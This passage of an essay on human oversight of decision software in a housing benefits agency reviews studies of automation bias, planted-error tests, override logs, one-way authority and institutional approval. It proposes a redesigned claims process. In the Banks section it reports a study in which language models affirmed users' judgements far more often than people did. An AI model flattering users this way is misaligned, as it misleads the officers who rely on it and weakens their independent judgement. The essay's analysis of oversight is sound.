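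Explanations work better when they make a suggestion quick to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than partial ones did, and partial ones did better than none. Anyone can check the length of a suggested path by adding up its parts. "High risk because of payment history" gives a loan officer nothing to check, but a link to the bank statement showing the missed payment lets her verify the claim in seconds.

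Showing the software's uncertainty is no more dependable. The radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities of disease became no more accurate on average. A display showing a 70% chance that a claimant is ineligible helps only if the figure is well calibrated and the officer knows which of the facts behind it she has already counted in her own judgment.

The agency could also stop showing a recommendation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. The housing agency could likewise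 replace "deny" with "declared income is £310 below the employer's figure for March". However, officers can also ignore a flag when it is right.

### Planted errors

An agency can test whether its officers catch the software's mistakes by giving them test files that contain such mistakes. *World of ScoreCraft* shows how to make the mistakes realistic. Participants classified sleep stages from recordings and saw recommendations for half of the segments. The researchers deliberately made a fifth of the recommendations wrong, choosing errors that experts commonly make.

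Such tests matter because experience doesn't reliably predict who will resist bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers' ratings didn't change. But in the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists too.

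If each of the four housing officers receives one planted error a day, the agency will have 92 results after 23 working days, enough to estimate a catch rate of around 40% to within 10 percentage points. This takes 48 minutes of officers' time a day. The agency also needs test files with correct outputs, to count how many correct outputs the officers wrongly change.

Bainbridge worried that staged failures would make operators lose trust in the system. This is less of a concern if officers know that test files exist and the agency never plants an error in a real claim. But the tests will probably overstate how well officers catch errors in ordinary work, because planted errors make errors more common and people pay more attention when they expect a test.

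### Second reviewers and override logs

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared screening in which an AI gave the first opinion with screening in which a radiologist did. In both, a radiologist gave the second opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

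Second opinions also create disagreements that somebody has to settle. The same paper reports that replacing one of two radiologists with AI in the ScreenTrustCAD study halved the number of independent readings but sent 38% more cases to arbitration. If the housing agency let either of two officers overturn the software, their wrongful changes would accumulate faster than their corrections. It makes more sense to use a second officer for the decisions that could do the most harm, and to keep the first officer's conclusion from her until she has reached her own.

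An override log can discourage overrides if officers expect to be penalised for appearing in it. Polish job centres logged every changed profile, and clerks changed hardly any. The housing agency could log agreements as well as overrides, with a short reason for each, and bar supervisors from using either count to appraise staff. The agency could still examine the totals. Green suggests checking overrides for racial disparities, which requires data about groups of claimants but not a ranking of officers. The evidence for removing the penalty is indirect, since Kentucky's judges, who faced none, differed from Polish clerks in many other ways.

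Setting a target for overrides would also be a mistake. Green argues that if people must often overrule a system, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

### One-way authority

Under one-way authority, software may grant a claim or queue it for a person, but may never refuse it. Canada's visa software works roughly like this. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies the rule to a model for allocating humanitarian aid, which ranks households and builds a review queue but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak trained the model on a synthetic population and compared its scores with four household surveys. These tests did not cover the people who would work through the queue, so the paper illustrates the rule but does not show how well it works in practice.

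The rule protects claimants best when every eligible person can be paid, which aid budgets don't allow. Humanitarian appeals in 2025 received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested, so a reviewer may never see the case of a household at the bottom of the queue. Its low rank then has the same effect as a refusal, but there is no decision to appeal. Ranking errors are also common. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach.

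A queue therefore needs a deadline. The housing agency could guarantee a decision within ten working days and pay provisionally if it missed that date. Delay would then cost the agency money instead of the claimant. Some provisional payments would be wrong, as would some automatic grants, so the agency would need to check a sample of both. One-way authority also does not stop an officer from signing every refusal in the queue without reading it.

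### Green's case for institutional oversight

These remedies all assume that the agency should use the software. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

He argues first that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Police in London, for example, judged live face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also argues that the policies make flawed software look safe and shift blame to junior staff. An agency can praise the software's precision and still blame the official when something goes wrong. Detroit police, for instance, arrested the wrong man in 2020 after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although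 he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's evidence shows that human oversight achieves much less than promised, but not that it makes decisions worse than software alone would. The judges in Dane County, for instance, did better than the score. Green wants agencies to prove that a system is justified before they adopt it, but he doesn't propose removing people.

An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since Green would ban some, such as face recognition by police. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is:

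| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy software | Software makes all or most decisions | People decide, using software only if tests show that it helps |
| Untrustworthy software | People decide, using software only if tests show that it helps | People decide alone |

Checking income against a limit belongs in the left-hand column, and judging exceptional hardship belongs in the right. If people and software will work together, the agency must test them together, first with lay participants and then with staff like its own, and keep monitoring them after launch. Gillis (2022), in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"*, gives another reason to test them together. Her model with two colleagues shows that hiding a characteristic such as race from the algorithm can widen disparities when the person using it is biased.

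The agency would publish its case and would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Green cites as a precedent a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Cost and delay are objections to this process, and a small council may have nobody who can run an experiment. But Green would apply the process only to high-stakes decisions, and lay participants are quick to recruit online. Councils that buy the same product could share those early tests, though each would still need to test the product under its own officers' workload.

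Delay can harm claimants as well as suppliers. Suppose officers working alone get 8% of 600 daily claims wrong, but would get 5% wrong with software. Waiting six months, or about 125 working days, would then lead to 2,250 avoidable mistakes. If the software makes decisions worse, waiting prevents mistakes. Nobody knows which is true before testing. A short randomised trial, with officers correcting errors before any letter goes out, would resolve this sooner than a long approval process.

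Software updates are also a problem, because agencies would keep outdated models if every retrained one needed a new vote. The agency could instead retest each significant update and return to the council only if the results got worse or the purpose changed. Claimants would still need legal rights of their own, since most voters don't claim housing support and might approve a system that saves money by refusing people who qualify.

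### Oversight beyond the individual case

Somebody has to keep the arrangement working after approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In the housing agency, the task layer consists of the claims, the software, the officers and their rules. The oversight layer consists of the people who oversee that work, along with their own tools and rules. One officer can belong to both, for instance by deciding a claim and also reporting that the software keeps misreading severance pay.

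The framework divides oversight into three levels. People at the real-time level correct or stop individual results. People at the systemic level look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the software or change the workflow around it. People at the compliance level enforce legal and contractual duties. At every level, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they pass on problems they can't fix. The officer can't retrain the software, so her report is useful only if it reaches someone who can.

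Seminar participants turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it helped participants see that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. However, the exercise didn't test whether organisations that complete the template make fewer mistakes.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks such schemes pay too little attention to how people work with each other. She argues that professional expertise develops through relationships, so oversight depends on the relationships among a system's users, between users and developers, and between users and the people their decisions affect. An officer who gets a confident answer from the system may stop asking her colleagues. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did,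 and users preferred the models that did so.

Banks offers a theory rather than trial evidence, but the remedy it suggests would take little time. If four officers spent an hour a week discussing difficult claims, the agency would lose 20 reviews out of 600. A developer who attended could learn about the severance payments directly.

### A redesigned housing process

The housing agency could combine these remedies as follows. Its software handles 600 claims a day and finds 480 of them clearly eligible.

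| Step | Who holds the power | Record that would show its use |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The elected council can approve, reject or withdraw the system | The published test results, the vote and any conditions |
| Sorting | The software can grant or queue a claim, but not refuse it | A log linking every refusal to an officer, and waiting times for queued claims |
| First judgement | An officer decides provisionally without seeing any output | A time-stamped decision with a short reason |
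| Comparison | The same officer sees factual flags and can keep or change her decision | Both decisions, and the reason for any change |
| Second judgement | If the flags turned a grant into a refusal, another officer decides afresh, and the claim succeeds if she would grant it | Her decision, made without seeing the first officer's or the flags |
| Reply | The claimant sees the proposed refusal and can answer it, and the officer can reverse it | The answer, the officer's response and the number of reversals |
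| Systemic review | The service manager can change the cut-off, the workload or the software | Planted-error results and the changes that followed |
| Compliance | An independent auditor can suspend automatic grants | Audit findings, suspension orders and the dates they took effect |

If the queue held only claims that the software hadn't cleared, officers could infer the software's view and would suspect every file. The agency therefore mixes 24 clearly eligible claims a day into the queue, unlabelled, and also uses them to check its automatic grants. This only partly hides the software's view, because five out of six real files in the queue are still ones the software didn't clear.

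Officers have 148 files to decide each day, including four planted ones. At 20 minutes each, including the comparison, that takes 2,960 minutes. If ten second judgements take 18 minutes each, 30 replies take 10 minutes each, and every officer spends an hour a week in the case meeting, the total is about 3,560 minutes a day, which ten officers can just manage. The agency has four officers now and needed 30 before it had software, so employing ten would still save 20 salaries, compared with the 26 that a supplier might promise.

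The time-stamped records would help the agency prove that it carried out an independent review under a law like Colorado's. They would also show where officers lack authority in practice. If officers often change grants to refusals after seeing a flag, and second officers usually reverse those refusals, the flags are misleading people and the manager should change them. If claimants send hundreds of replies and no officer ever reverses a refusal, the auditor should read a sample of the replies and ask the officers what would happen to them if they reversed one.
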